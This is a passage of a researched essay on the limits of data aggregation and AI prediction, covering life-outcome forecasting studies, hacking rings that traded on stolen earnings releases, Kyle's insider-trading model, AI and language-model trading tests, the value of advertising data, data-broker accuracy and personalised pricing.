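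Crude measurement has a similar effect. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. The same answer covered both mild coolness and her own situation, which included physical fights and a mother who sometimes kicked her out of the house. A more detailed record would have separated her from others who gave that answer.

These stories can't show how much each cause contributes, since families were explaining their lives in hindsight. The learning error is easier to reason about. The teams had 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and considered them only singly and in pairs, a model would have 500,500 effects to estimate. Data on more people would reduce this error, as would a better model, particularly a language model that has already learned how an apprenticeship relates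 to a trade. Neither would reduce the irreducible error. Adding variables does, but it also leaves fewer people who are alike on all of them to learn from, so Lundberg and colleagues warn that the total error can rise.

The winning register model in PreFer had data on four million people to learn from, but its predictions improved very little after the first 100,000. At least for births, a state that already has records on its whole population would need different information to improve its predictions, because it has no more people to add.

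### Messages, location and spending

Defenders of the claim about aggregation can reply that these researchers lacked the most revealing data. The Fragile Families organisers left out genetic and geographic information for privacy, and the Dutch organisers left out medical treatment. Neither contest included anyone's messages, movements or card payments. Hennessey's texts would have revealed far more about her home than the survey did.

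Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues (2021) tested part of this objection in *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics*. They followed 521 students at a Danish technical university for two years, recording their class attendance, phone use in class, time on campus and social contacts, and gave them personality questionnaires. A model using these data sorted students into low, medium and high grades with a balanced accuracy of 43%, where guessing would give 33%. A model using only family background and school results from before university reached 58%. Adding the two years of tracking data to this second model did not improve its accuracy.

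That is good evidence against the idea that more intimate data must predict better, but grades are a special case because schools keep good records of past grades. The researchers had also reduced the tracking data to a few measures, and they had no message text or spending data. People's own words may predict better. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by Britons born in 1958, and the models' predictions came close to or beat those from genetic data or expert assessment. But much of that is inferring what someone is already like, as when models infer location and income from ordinary comments.

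Messages would probably help most in predicting things people plan. A couple's texts might reveal the intention that the Dutch survey had to ask about and the registers lacked. But knowing the plan raised the prediction score only to 0.64, and the rest of the survey raised it to 0.76. None of these studies combined messages, location and spending, so it is unknown how much more these data would improve predictions.

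Private data would also be up to date, which may matter more than how intimate it is. An aggregator reading messages every day would learn of the death of Bella's father that evening, so it would not need to predict it six years ahead. Lundberg and colleagues expect prediction to be easier over very short periods. However, an aggregator that waits for newer data has less time to act before the outcome occurs.

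### Forecasting public events

Forecasts of public events offer some evidence on whether better AI is raising the limit on how well outcomes can be predicted. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that asks AI systems about conflicts, economic figures and other events before the answers are known. In 2024 the best human forecasters were clearly ahead. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, thought that month that the best people might still be ahead, with parity about six months away. The human forecasts all date from 2024, and Good Judgment,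 a firm that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison becomes less reliable every month. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August reliably beat the market price they were given with the question. AI has therefore caught up with expert judgment quickly, but has not clearly gone beyond what a crowd of traders already knew. It also had news and market prices to work from, which don't exist for questions such as whether a particular child will leave school.

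### Small advantages over many people

Weak predictions can still be valuable to an organisation that deals with thousands of people. About 15% of the Dutch adults in the registers had a child within three years, compared with 55% of those the best register model picked. A company selling prams would waste far less money with that list, and the wrong names on it would matter little to the company. A landlord who turned away every family with an 11% risk of eviction might also make more money, although eight out of nine of those families would have kept their homes. The landlord has power over these families because they need somewhere to live, and he can use that power even when the prediction is poor.

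A landlord with many tenants can profit from predictions that are only slightly better than chance, because the errors are spread over many people. Investors can do the same over many bets, but only if the price does not already reflect what they know. Someone who wants to know what one particular official or general will do cannot spread the errors this way.

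## Trading on stolen and on public company information

A share price already reflects most of what investors know about a company, so a trader can expect to profit only from information the price doesn't yet reflect. This may be news the public hasn't seen or a conclusion other investors have failed to draw from public facts. American prosecutors have documented two large thefts of unpublished earnings news, including how much traders made from it. Researchers have also tested AI systems that traded on public information alone.

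### Press releases stolen before publication

Companies listed on American stock exchanges report their earnings every quarter, usually after trading ends at 4 p.m. Many send the announcement several hours earlier to a newswire, a firm that distributes press releases. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers based in Ukraine broke into three of the largest newswires, Marketwired, PR Newswire and Business Wire, and sold the unpublished releases to traders. The traders paid partly with a share of their profits, and some gave the hackers access to their brokerage accounts so they could check the profits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, sued 32 defendants in August 2015 and put their total profit at more than $100 million (SEC, 2015).

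The hackers stole far more press releases than the traders used. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, alleged in *Nine People Charged In Largest Known Computer Hacking And Securities Fraud Scheme* that the ring took about 150,000 releases and traded on just over 800 of them, gaining about $30 million. That is about one release in 190, with an average gain of $37,500. The true share must be higher, because these charges covered only nine people and the hackers had many other customers. But most of the releases would have been little use to traders, because most press releases announce things like a new product or a new executive, which barely move the share price. *Newswire hacker case reveals how traders with private information make choices* (2022), a summary of academic research on the case, puts the number of releases at 9,000, probably because it counts only earnings news.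 The 800 known cases would be about one in eleven of those.

Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2026), in *Price Revelation from Insider Trades*, compared 724 announcements that the ring is known to have traded on with others that the hackers could have read. The traders favoured large companies that many analysts followed and whose shares were cheap to trade. They also favoured announcements in which the earnings figures and the wording were both positive or both negative. When the two conflicted, even someone who had read the release could not be sure how the price would react. Some of this pattern may be due to prosecutors' choice of cases, since they had reason to pick those that were easiest to prove.

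The ring bet that shares in the medical company Edwards Lifesciences would fall. They traded at between $82 and $86 on the afternoon of 23 April 2013 and closed the next day at $64.60. A week later, another company sent a newswire a warning that its revenue and earnings would be lower than it had forecast. The newswire published the warning 36 minutes after receiving it, but traders began betting against the company's shares within the first ten minutes and made $511,000.

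At 2,000 tokens each, all 150,000 releases come to 300 million tokens, which the cheapest language models of 2025 could read for $30. With one, the traders might have found more releases worth using, but reading was probably not their slowest step. They had to wait for companies to upload their news and then place their trades before the market closed.

### How the SEC found the traders

The SEC caught the ring by aggregating trading records. Fortune (2016) describes an SEC unit that searches billions of these records, going back 15 years, for people who repeatedly trade just before company news. Working with the brokerage industry's own regulator, the SEC looked for trades that had moved prices before announcements, then investigated who had placed them. The traders had spread their trades over many accounts, but Akey and colleagues note that the account owners belonged to the same families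 and social circles. The arrest of one of the hackers in Mexico also helped the investigators.

A court froze the defendants' assets on the day the SEC filed its complaint, and the SEC settled with some of the foreign traders about a month later. A judge sentenced Vitaly Korchevsky, a former hedge fund manager whose trades had made more than $17 million, to five years in prison (U.S. Secret Service, 2019). Ukraine did not extradite the defendants who lived there.

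Still, the scheme had lasted five years, and trading patterns may point to the wrong people. In 2019 the SEC accused another group of traders of using earnings reports that hackers had stolen from the SEC's own computers. Bloomberg Law's *The SEC Got Hacked* (2025) asks in its headline whether those traders did it.

### Reports stolen from filing agents

Vladislav Klyushin, who owned a Moscow technology company called M-13, ran a similar scheme between 2018 and 2020. His group broke into two filing agents, Toppan Merrill and Donnelley Financial Solutions, which help companies prepare reports for the SEC. The hackers logged in repeatedly with employees' stolen passwords and downloaded earnings reports before publication.

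According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*, the group made about $93 million from investments of roughly $9 million. It traded around more than 2,000 earnings announcements, so the average gain per announcement was at most about $46,500. Over the same period, the group lost close to $10 million on trades unrelated to earnings, which suggests that its members were not good investors without the stolen reports.

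They were also poor at analysing the reports they stole. The same office's *Brief for the United States* (2024) quotes a chat in which two of Klyushin's colleagues discussed hiring an analyst. They worried that the analyst would realise the data was real, and one suggested mixing in fake documents. A language model running on their own computers would have let them get the reports analysed without telling anyone else. It might also have raised their success rate. When a company's earnings differed greatly from analysts' forecasts, Klyushin traded in the right direction about 85% of the time. Because the download logs were incomplete, nobody can tell how many of his mistakes involved a report he had seen.

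In 2020 Klyushin's broker, Saxo Bank, asked him to explain the good timing of his trades. To hide that he was trading on stolen information, he credited an application called Preston, which he said combined data from public sources and recommended trades. When bank staff tried a demonstration version, it seemed to do little more than display news and social media posts.

Several mistakes led investigators to M-13. For example, one of its staff updated his personal iTunes account from an internet address that someone used four minutes later to steal a company's earnings data. Klyushin's trades were further evidence. The two filing agents handled 44% of earnings filings, but their clients accounted for 343 (96%) of his 356 earnings trades. About 157 would be expected if he had chosen companies without regard to their filing agent.

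Klyushin's advantage lasted only as long as his access. He virtually stopped trading on the earnings of Toppan Merrill's clients after the company shut the hackers out in January 2020, and on any company's earnings after Donnelley did the same in August. Swiss police arrested him in 2021, and an American court sentenced him to nine years in prison. He served only part of the sentence before returning to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

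Someone with every company's unpublished reports would be harder to catch this way, because their trades would not cluster around one filing agent's clients. They would still be right about surprises suspiciously often, unless they made some losing trades on purpose, which would reduce their profit.

### What perfect information can earn

Neither ring could make unlimited money by betting more on each report, because heavy buying pushes up the price the buyer pays. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the standard model of this limit. In its simplest version, trading happens once, and an insider knows exactly what a share will be worth. Other people buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Dealers called market makers see only the total of everyone's orders and can't tell who placed them, so they raise the price by a fixed amount, λ, for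 every share of net buying.

Suppose the insider knows that a share is worth *g* dollars more than its current price. Buying *x* shares raises the price by λ*x*, so the expected profit is

*x*(*g* − λ*x*)

This is largest when *x* = *g*/(2λ), which means that the insider stops buying once their own orders have closed half the gap. Market makers, for their part, set λ just high enough to recover from uninformed traders what they lose to the insider. If *S* is the uncertainty in the share's value and *U* is the typical size of the uninformed traders' net orders (both measured as standard deviations), then λ = *S*/(2*U*) and the insider's expected profit is

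*S* × *U* / 2

With an uncertainty of $5 and uninformed orders of 200,000 shares, the expected profit is $500,000 and λ is $1 per 80,000 shares. An insider who knows that the share is underpriced by $5 buys 200,000 shares, pushes the price up by $2.50, and gains $2.50 on each. Buying 400,000 shares would push the price up by the full $5 and leave no profit.

The formula has no term for intelligence or computing power, because the insider in the model already knows the share's value. Profits are larger only when that value is more uncertain to other traders or when there is more uninformed trading. The insider controls neither, so even perfect information yields a limited profit per event.

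The limit gets tighter when several people have the same information. If the model has *n* insiders who all know the share's value and compete with one another, each can expect to earn

*S* × *U* / (√*n* × (*n* + 1))

In the example, ten insiders would earn about $29,000 each, or $287,000 in total. Each customer the newswire hackers added probably made the stolen releases less valuable to the others.

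The hackers repeatedly gained and lost access to different newswires, which gave researchers an unusual chance to check the model. Akey and colleagues compared announcements the ring could have read with similar ones it could not, about 44,000 in all. When the hackers had access, prices moved about 15% less in response to earnings surprises once the news came out, because trading had already moved them part of the way. For the announcements that the SEC named in its case, the reduction was as high as 50%. In Kyle's one-period model, an insider's trades also move the price halfway on average, though the close match may be a coincidence.

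Market makers responded much as the model predicts. Trading became more expensive on afternoons when the hackers had access, but not in the mornings, before most releases had arrived. An earlier draft, *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2019), also found signs that professional traders had noticed the unusual activity and traded in the same direction. They probably used up some of the profit without seeing a stolen release.

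### Limits on scale and speed

The most successful legal trading operation, the Medallion fund, has run into a similar limit. The fund is run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies and uses mathematical models to find small, short-lived patterns in prices. Gregory Zuckerman reports in his 2019 history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, that the fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018.

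If Medallion had begun with $10 billion and reinvested everything at 66% a year, it would have had about $1.6 trillion after ten years. After twenty it would have had about $250 trillion, more than the value of all the world's listed shares. Renaissance has instead kept the fund at around $10 billion and paid out the profits, mostly to its own staff. A trading method's capacity is the amount of money it can use before its own trades remove the profit. At a fixed size of $10 billion, a 66% return yields $6.6 billion a year, which makes the fund's owners very rich but does not grow exponentially. Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors, which have had much lower returns.

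The rewards for speed alone are also limited. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain open on another for a few millionths of a second. Fast traders race to accept those offers before the traders who made them can cancel. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races using 2015 data from the London Stock Exchange, which also recorded the attempts that came too late.

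They found about one race a minute in a typical large company's shares. Races most often lasted between five and ten millionths of a second, and the average prize was about £2. Six firms won more than 80% of the races. The researchers estimated that such races were worth around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. A trader who becomes twice as fast may take more of that sum from the others, but the total does not grow. Today's language models are far too slow to compete, since they take at least a noticeable fraction of a second to answer.

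### An AI analyst in past markets

Reading public information more thoroughly than other investors could be worth more than reacting to prices a little sooner. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes how Ed deHaan and colleagues tried to measure how much money fund managers had missed by not reading public information thoroughly enough. They judged results by alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market and to known common factors doesn't explain. For example, a fund that rises 10% when the market rises 10% has earned no alpha.

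The researchers trained what they call an AI analyst on market data from 1980 to 1990 to learn how 170 public variables related to later share returns. They then gave it the actual holdings of about 3,300 American mutual funds, one quarter at a time, from 1990 to 2020. Each quarter it sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance and replaced weak holdings with similar but more promising ones. It moved money from the very worst holdings into an index fund. The adjusted portfolio kept roughly the same level of risk and number of shares as the original. The AI started each quarter from the manager's real holdings, so its gains did not build up over time.

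The average manager had earned $2.8 million of alpha a quarter, and the AI's changes would have added another $17.1 million. The AI beat 93% of managers. DeHaan and his colleagues doubted the result and spent a year looking for an error, but found none. The AI relied mostly on simple variables, such as company size and trading volume, but combined them in complicated ways. The researchers conclude that public information is expensive to use well, even when the data is free.

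However, the experiment gave one fund at a time a tool that no investor of the 1990s had. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, says that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used it. One reason is that, before costs, investors can earn alpha only at other investors' expense. At $17.1 million a quarter, a thousand funds using the AI at once would need to take $68 billion a year from everyone else. They would also be trying to buy and sell many of the same shares.

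### Language models as traders

Two tests published in 2026 gave language models money to invest in simulated markets, and the models showed little skill at choosing shares in either. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, KTD-FIN, in which ten models traded shares in large Chinese companies using market data from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers hid the companies' names and the dates, because a model may remember how a well-known share performed. In one check, a model recommended buying shares in a company as a "defensive blue-chip" when it could see the name, but declined to trade in all 25 tests when given the same numbers without names.

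Five of the ten models earned more than the market index, which rose 36.9%. The researchers then divided each model's return into three parts:

return = common market movement + style exposure + selection alpha

Style exposure is the gain from favouring a type of share, such as recent winners, that did well as a group. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus had an average return of 70.3%, of which 41.8 percentage points came from the market and 29.2 from style exposure. Its choice of individual shares, measured as selection alpha, lowered its return by 0.7 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the best selection alpha, at 0.2%. The other nine models scored below zero, with the worst at −77.8%. The four models with the lowest selection alpha traded the most.

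KTD-FIN included no news or company filings, so it could not test how well a model reads them. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gave news to six small and mid-size models and tested them on 56 large American companies in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of 2026. None of the 91 runs produced a statistically significant alpha, but a single run could have detected only an alpha of roughly 14% a year or more. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

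Wang also replaced each share in the models' decisions with a random one from the same industry on the same day, and the random shares did about as well. All five models that traded regularly tended to buy shares in companies with good news, but such news did not predict the following week's returns. Wang also tested two of the models without headlines, and then with headlines about the wrong companies. Neither change measurably reduced their returns or made their decisions worse.

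In one check, Wang compared trading on news before it was public with trading on it afterward. He tested a rule that buys shares after a headline reports good earnings and bets against them after a headline reports bad earnings. Many simulations match headlines to prices by date alone, so a simulated trader can act at the 4 p.m. price on news that came out at 4:05. On 178 headlines published after the close, the rule appeared to gain 1.03% per trade with this mistake. When Wang used the correct times and let the rule trade only from the next morning, it lost 0.08% per trade.

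The faulty simulation accidentally gave the trader early access to news, the same advantage the newswire hackers got by theft. On a $1 million trade, the same rule applied to the same headlines gained $10,300 with early access and lost about $800 without it. In this test, almost all the value of the news came from having it before the market closed.

### Why both results can be true

The tests of language models don't contradict the AI analyst study, partly because the tools were different. DeHaan and colleagues trained a system specifically to predict returns and spread its small advantages over thousands of portfolios and thirty years. The language models had no such training. Those in Wang's study held at most ten companies each, so luck had more influence on their results. KTD-FIN also tested conventional prediction models trained on past prices, and the best of these returned 86.6%,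 slightly more than the best language model's 85.3%. But the 86.6% is a raw return, and much of it may also have come from market and style exposure.

Competition is another likely reason. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that prices cannot reflect all available information if gathering it costs anything. If they did, nobody could recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough to reward the people who correct them.

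If it costs $100,000 in analysts' time to discover that a company's shares are too cheap, a mistake that would earn a trader less than that can remain in the price indefinitely. If a language model can do the same research for $100, traders can profit from finding much smaller mistakes, and their trades will remove them. The first to use the model may make large profits, but as others adopt it, the reward for this kind of research falls towards its new, lower cost. The AI analyst was always the first because it had no rivals with the same tool in the simulation. Wang's models traded in markets where professional investors already used computers to read the news, and he could not measure any remaining price movement to exploit an hour after a headline appeared.

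The argument is weaker if one investor has a much better system and keeps it secret. That investor could keep profiting, up to the limit that Kyle describes, until competitors catch up. But trading reveals some of the secret, because other traders can see prices move even when they don't know why.

AI may also let traders copy one another's methods. *Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) used past behaviour and public data to predict whether mutual fund managers would buy, sell or hold each share in the next quarter. Its models were right 71% of the time, and almost always right for some managers. That is far better than most predictions of people's lives, perhaps because much of a manager's work is routine.

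But the routine part of the work had the least value. Over the following year, the least predictable managers earned 0.79% more than the most predictable ones. The shares in which managers' decisions were hardest to predict also outperformed those in which they were easiest to predict, by 4.24% at an annual rate. An AI system that imitates the average manager would therefore mostly reproduce decisions that earn little. Knowing that a large fund is about to buy could still be valuable to someone who buys first, but they couldn't tell which day to buy from a prediction for the whole quarter.

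### Stronger models and private records

The tests do not show how well the best AI systems of late 2026 can trade. Wang used small and mid-size models, and Zhu and colleagues used larger ones that their developers have since replaced. Neither test measured the value of reading quickly. Wang's models made decisions only once every five trading days and saw at most three headlines about each company. An agent that read every filing and news report as it appeared might do better, and so might an unreleased model or a trading firm's in-house system. A firm with a profitable system would have good reason not to publish the results.

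Aggregation could matter most with private data, which none of these tests included either. Both rings stole finished announcements, each valuable by itself. Someone who could read a company's internal messages, or combine its customers' card payments and movements, might estimate its earnings weeks before anyone wrote the announcement. Hedge funds already buy card and location data for this purpose, although several funds may buy the same data and compete away part of its value.

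Learning the news earlier raises the insider's profit, but less than proportionally. Kyle also considered an insider who can trade continuously and hide among the uninformed orders. This insider's expected profit is *S* × *U*, twice as much as before, with *U* measured over the whole period. If uninformed orders on different days are unrelated, *U* grows with the square root of time. Knowing a company's earnings ten days ahead would therefore be worth about three times as much as knowing them one day ahead, and knowing them a hundred days ahead ten times as much.

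About 4,000 companies are listed on American exchanges, and each reports four times a year, which makes 16,000 announcements. Someone who made $500,000 on each one, as in the earlier example, would make roughly $8 billion a year. That is more than Medallion would make at its usual rate of return, and about a tenth of American spending on the national intelligence programme. At Klyushin's average of $46,500, the total would be about $740 million. Earlier access would increase these figures, as would trading on takeovers and other news that this rough calculation leaves out.

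The profit could also be lower, because regular insider trading would drive away many uninformed traders. In Kyle's model, the insider's profit ultimately comes from these traders, who get worse prices because market makers must protect themselves. If someone traded on inside information before every announcement, uninformed traders would lose money every time, and many would learn to wait until the news was out. The insider's profit rises and falls with *U*, so it would then shrink.

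## Advertising and individual prices based on personal data

By the rough estimate above, trading on every American earnings announcement before publication might bring in $8 billion a year. Meta and Google together legally earn about sixty times that amount from advertising. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported advertising revenue of $196.2 billion for 2025, about 98% of its total revenue. That is roughly $55 for each of the 3.58 billion people who use its apps on an average day. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $294.7 billion from advertising in the same year.

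Personal data accounts for only part of these companies' advertising revenue. Advertisers pay partly to reach an audience at all, and partly to reach the right people within it, which is the part that depends on data about individuals. Newspapers and television channels sold advertising for generations while knowing little about who was reading or watching.

### Audience and data

Google earns most of its advertising revenue on its own services, which gives a first indication of how much the audience matters. In 2025, Search and other services such as Maps and Gmail brought in $224.5 billion, and YouTube another $40.4 billion. Ads on other companies' websites and apps brought in $29.8 billion. For these ads, Google supplies the advertisers and the technology but not the audience, and it passes most of the money on to the owners of the sites and apps. Revenue from these ads fell by 2% that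 year, while search revenue grew by 13%.

Search is very profitable because people type in what they want. Someone who searches for car insurance is a good prospect for an insurer even if Google knows nothing else about them. Google also pays heavily for its audience. In 2025 it paid partners $59.9 billion, which includes payments to phone makers and browser companies for sending it searches and to sites that show its ads. But its accounts don't show how much of its revenue depends on personal data, because Google uses that data on its own services too.

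*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) measured the value of one kind of data more directly, through an experiment at Meta covering more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Many online shops install a pixel, a piece of code that reports purchases to Meta. Meta trains a model on these reports to predict who will buy, and shows the shop's ads to those people. The experiment studied what would happen if Meta could not use such data from outside its own apps.

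For a small share of each campaign, Meta showed the ad to people who were likely to click on it instead of people who were likely to buy. Meta can observe clicks in its own apps. Under both methods, it withheld the ad from some users at random. Some people would have bought the product without the ad, so the researchers counted only the additional customers among those who could see it.

At the median, a new customer cost $38.16 with the outside data and would cost $49.93 without it, an increase of 31%. Small advertisers lost the most without it. The data is valuable, but even with it, a typical advertiser has to spend about $38 to change one person's decision about a purchase.

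Slides on an earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (2023), explain that the researchers changed only what the model predicted and kept the same information about each user. The 31% therefore measures the value of learning who bought something, and gives little indication of how ads would perform if Meta knew nothing about its users. The researchers also warn that advertising prices might change if every advertiser lost the data at once.

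If all of Meta's advertisers won 24% fewer customers per dollar, as these figures imply, and cut their payments to match, Meta would lose about $46 billion in revenue a year and keep $150 billion. Meta expected a smaller loss when Apple began requiring iPhone apps in 2021 to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. It expected to lose about $10 billion in 2022, less than a tenth of its revenue. However, some users still gave permission, and Meta found other ways to measure sales.

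### How accurate bought profiles are

Companies without billions of users can buy personal data from data brokers, which collect it from websites, apps, shops and public records. Brokers often sell it as segments, lists of web browsers whose users supposedly share a trait, such as being men aged 25 to 54. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) checked more than 90 segments from 19 brokers against what people had said about themselves.

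On average, only 24.4% of the people in the brokers' segments for men aged 25 to 54 belonged there. Such men made up about 26.5% of internet users, so choosing people at random would apparently have worked better. That comparison may be unfair to the brokers, because most of the data covered only men aged 25 to 44. Men in that narrower range made up about 18% of users, by the same paper's population figures, which would make the segments somewhat better than chance.

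Labels for sex alone were right 42.3% of the time. They were less accurate in households with children, probably because families share devices. Labels for interests were right much more often. For example, 87.4% of the people labelled as interested in sport were interested in it, compared with about 67% of the general population.

In a separate test, six advertising platforms used software to choose both the data and the websites for a campaign aimed at men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of their ads reached men in that age group, ranging from 40% to 72%. Neumann and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from better data rather than better choices of website.

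Broker data doesn't seem to have improved much since. Neumann told The Record that the profiles many brokers sold in 2024 were no better than those he had measured eight years earlier (*'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*). In 2025 the Coalition for Innovative Media Measurement (CIMM) published an audit of nearly a billion records from six data providers that link internet connections to homes and email addresses. The auditors checked the records against the customer lists of internet and television companies. The providers had the right postal address 13% of the time and the right email address 16%.

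Truthset, which carried out the audit, also found an average error rate of 55% across 25 demographic categories, according to Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing* in early 2026. But Truthset sells data-quality checks, so it has a commercial interest in finding errors, as PPC Land's *IP-based CTV targeting fails 3 in 4 times, Adstra study finds* points out.

Combining records multiplies these errors. Truthset's *Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) gives an example in which 51% of email addresses lead to the right home and 43% of demographic labels are right. Both are right in only about 21% of cases, before anyone links the home to an internet connection. This calculation slightly understates the accuracy, because some of the wrong people will have the desired trait by chance. Aggregation reveals more only if the links between the records are correct.

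Brokers also have a reason to tolerate mistakes, because they can sell a person's profile more often if it appears in more segments. Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at a large advertising agency, told The Record that she had seen the same person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic donor.

Some broker data is better than this. The worst errors tend to come from guesses based on browsing, whereas records of actual events can be accurate. The Record describes phone location data as the dangerous exception, since it has exposed a Catholic priest's private life and visits to reproductive health clinics. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) describes what brokers sent a researcher who requested her or his own file. One company sent past and current car insurance policies, with numbers and dates, while two others had wrongly inferred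 that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish.

### Why an advertiser can live with bad data

As with the pram seller's list, wrong names cost an advertiser little, but the advertiser also has to pay for the targeting. At the average prices that Neumann and colleagues collected, a thousand untargeted banner ads cost $1.67 and reach about 265 men aged 25 to 54, at 0.63 cents each. With data and targeting software, the thousand ads cost $4.20 and reach 590 of these men, at 0.71 cents each, which is slightly worse value. For video ads, which cost more to begin with, targeting lowers the cost of reaching each man from 4.5 cents to 3.2 cents, even though 41% of the ads still go to the wrong people.

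Suppose a correct guess gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*. Acting on a guess that has a probability *p* of being right pays, on average, when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

An ad that costs half a cent to show and brings in 2 cents from the right viewer breaks even if the advertiser picks the right viewer one time in four. A company that wants to discredit a named critic by publishing something from a data broker's file needs to be much surer. If a true accusation is worth $100,000 to the company and a false one would cost it $1 million in damages, it must be about 91% sure the accusation is true to break even.

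Broker files on named people rarely justify that much confidence. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025) studied companies that find and remove people's records from brokers' websites. Participants judged that only 41.1% of the records these companies found for them were correct. The removal companies probably caused some of the errors by matching people to the wrong records, but anyone else searching for a particular person could do the same.

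However, someone interested in only one person can spend more time and money checking the data. The company in the example could pay an investigator for a week, while an advertiser won't spend an hour verifying a viewer's age. Poor data may then still be useful as a list of leads, as long as there is independent evidence to check them against.

### Charging each buyer a different price

Sellers can also use personal data to estimate the most each customer would pay. Suppose three people would pay up to $10, $20 and $30 for a product, and ignore the cost of making it. If everyone pays the same price, the seller earns $40 by charging $20, but only $30 by charging either $10 or $30. A seller who knows the most each person would pay can charge them that amount and earn $60.

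Of the extra $20, half comes from the first buyer, who could not afford the product before, and half from the third, who now pays $10 more. The seller needs very good information to earn all of it. A seller who overestimated each buyer's limit by $1 would sell nothing, while one who underestimated it by $1 would still earn $57. An unsure seller therefore has to set prices cautiously and give up some of the gain.

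Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested this with ZipRecruiter, an American job-advertising website that was charging small companies $99 a month. In 2015 the researchers showed each of 7,867 potential customers one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 cut the share who signed up by only a quarter. They then estimated how each customer's response to price depended on facts the customer had entered when registering, such as the type of job and the benefits offered.

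| Pricing | Price per month | Expected revenue per potential customer |
|---|---|---|
| Original price | $99 | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 |
| Personal prices, capped | $126 to $499 | $42.21 |
| Personal prices, no cap | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 |

An extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue and profit were nearly the same. Charging every customer the best single price raised profit by 55%, and personal prices raised it by another 19%. Almost two thirds of the total improvement therefore came from correcting a price that was too low, which required a pricing experiment but no data about individuals. A second experiment with new customers supported the predicted gains.

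Even the 19% depends on charging some customers thousands of dollars, although nobody in the first experiment had paid more than $399. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499, and with that cap the gain falls to 8%. The customers were also businesses that had no reason to lie when they registered, and some might have answered differently if they had known that their answers would affect the price. ZipRecruiter raised its price to $249 for everyone and kept that base price for years.

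Other markets may offer smaller or larger gains. Dubé and Misra cite an earlier estimate that basing Netflix's prices on demographic data alone would raise its profit by 0.8%. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises a simulation of a ride-hailing service in which a single profit-maximising price almost tripled the platform's profit before any personalisation. Drivers had previously competed for rides by bidding, so the platform had not been using its power to set prices.

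Personal prices would have been lower than the best single price, $327, for more than 60% of ZipRecruiter's customers. The technology industry's trade association, CCIA, uses this result to argue that personal pricing mostly works as a discount for price-sensitive people. But customers as a whole would have been worse off than at $327, because the rest would have paid so much more. Every personal price was also above the $99 that customers had been paying.

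### Individual prices in practice

It is not clear how many companies set prices this way. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings from its staff on "surveillance pricing". The staff had examined documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients between them, from grocery shops to online casinos. The tools could use a person's location, purchases, browsing and mouse movements to choose which prices, discounts or products to show them.

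Several suppliers described revenue growth of 2 to 5%, and several claimed that profit margins rose by 1 to 4%. These figures are the suppliers' own and don't separate the effect of individual prices from that of other improvements, such as adjusting prices by shop or automating the work. Their clients often provided the customer data themselves.

The FTC's press release said that retailers frequently used personal information to set individual prices, but the staff's summaries give no count of these retailers, and their examples are hypothetical. In one, a shop shows more expensive baby thermometers to someone it has identified as a new parent. Some suppliers disputed that their tools set individual prices. The commissioners voted 3–2 to release the findings. One of the two dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman a few days later. In July 2026, the FTC's website still described the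 study as under way.

It is difficult to tell from outside whether a company uses personal data to set individual prices. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and other groups found that the delivery service Instacart was showing people different prices for the same groceries at the same shop. Instacart said these were random tests that did not use personal data, and soon ended them. A shopper who sees only one price can't tell whether it is random or based on personal data, or even whether anyone else is paying less.

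The law mainly requires disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Online sellers in the European Union have had a similar duty since 2022. Neither rule bans such pricing, but a seller that has to disclose it risks losing customers to one that doesn't have to. That risk may limit profits more than errors in the data do.

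### When more data stops helping

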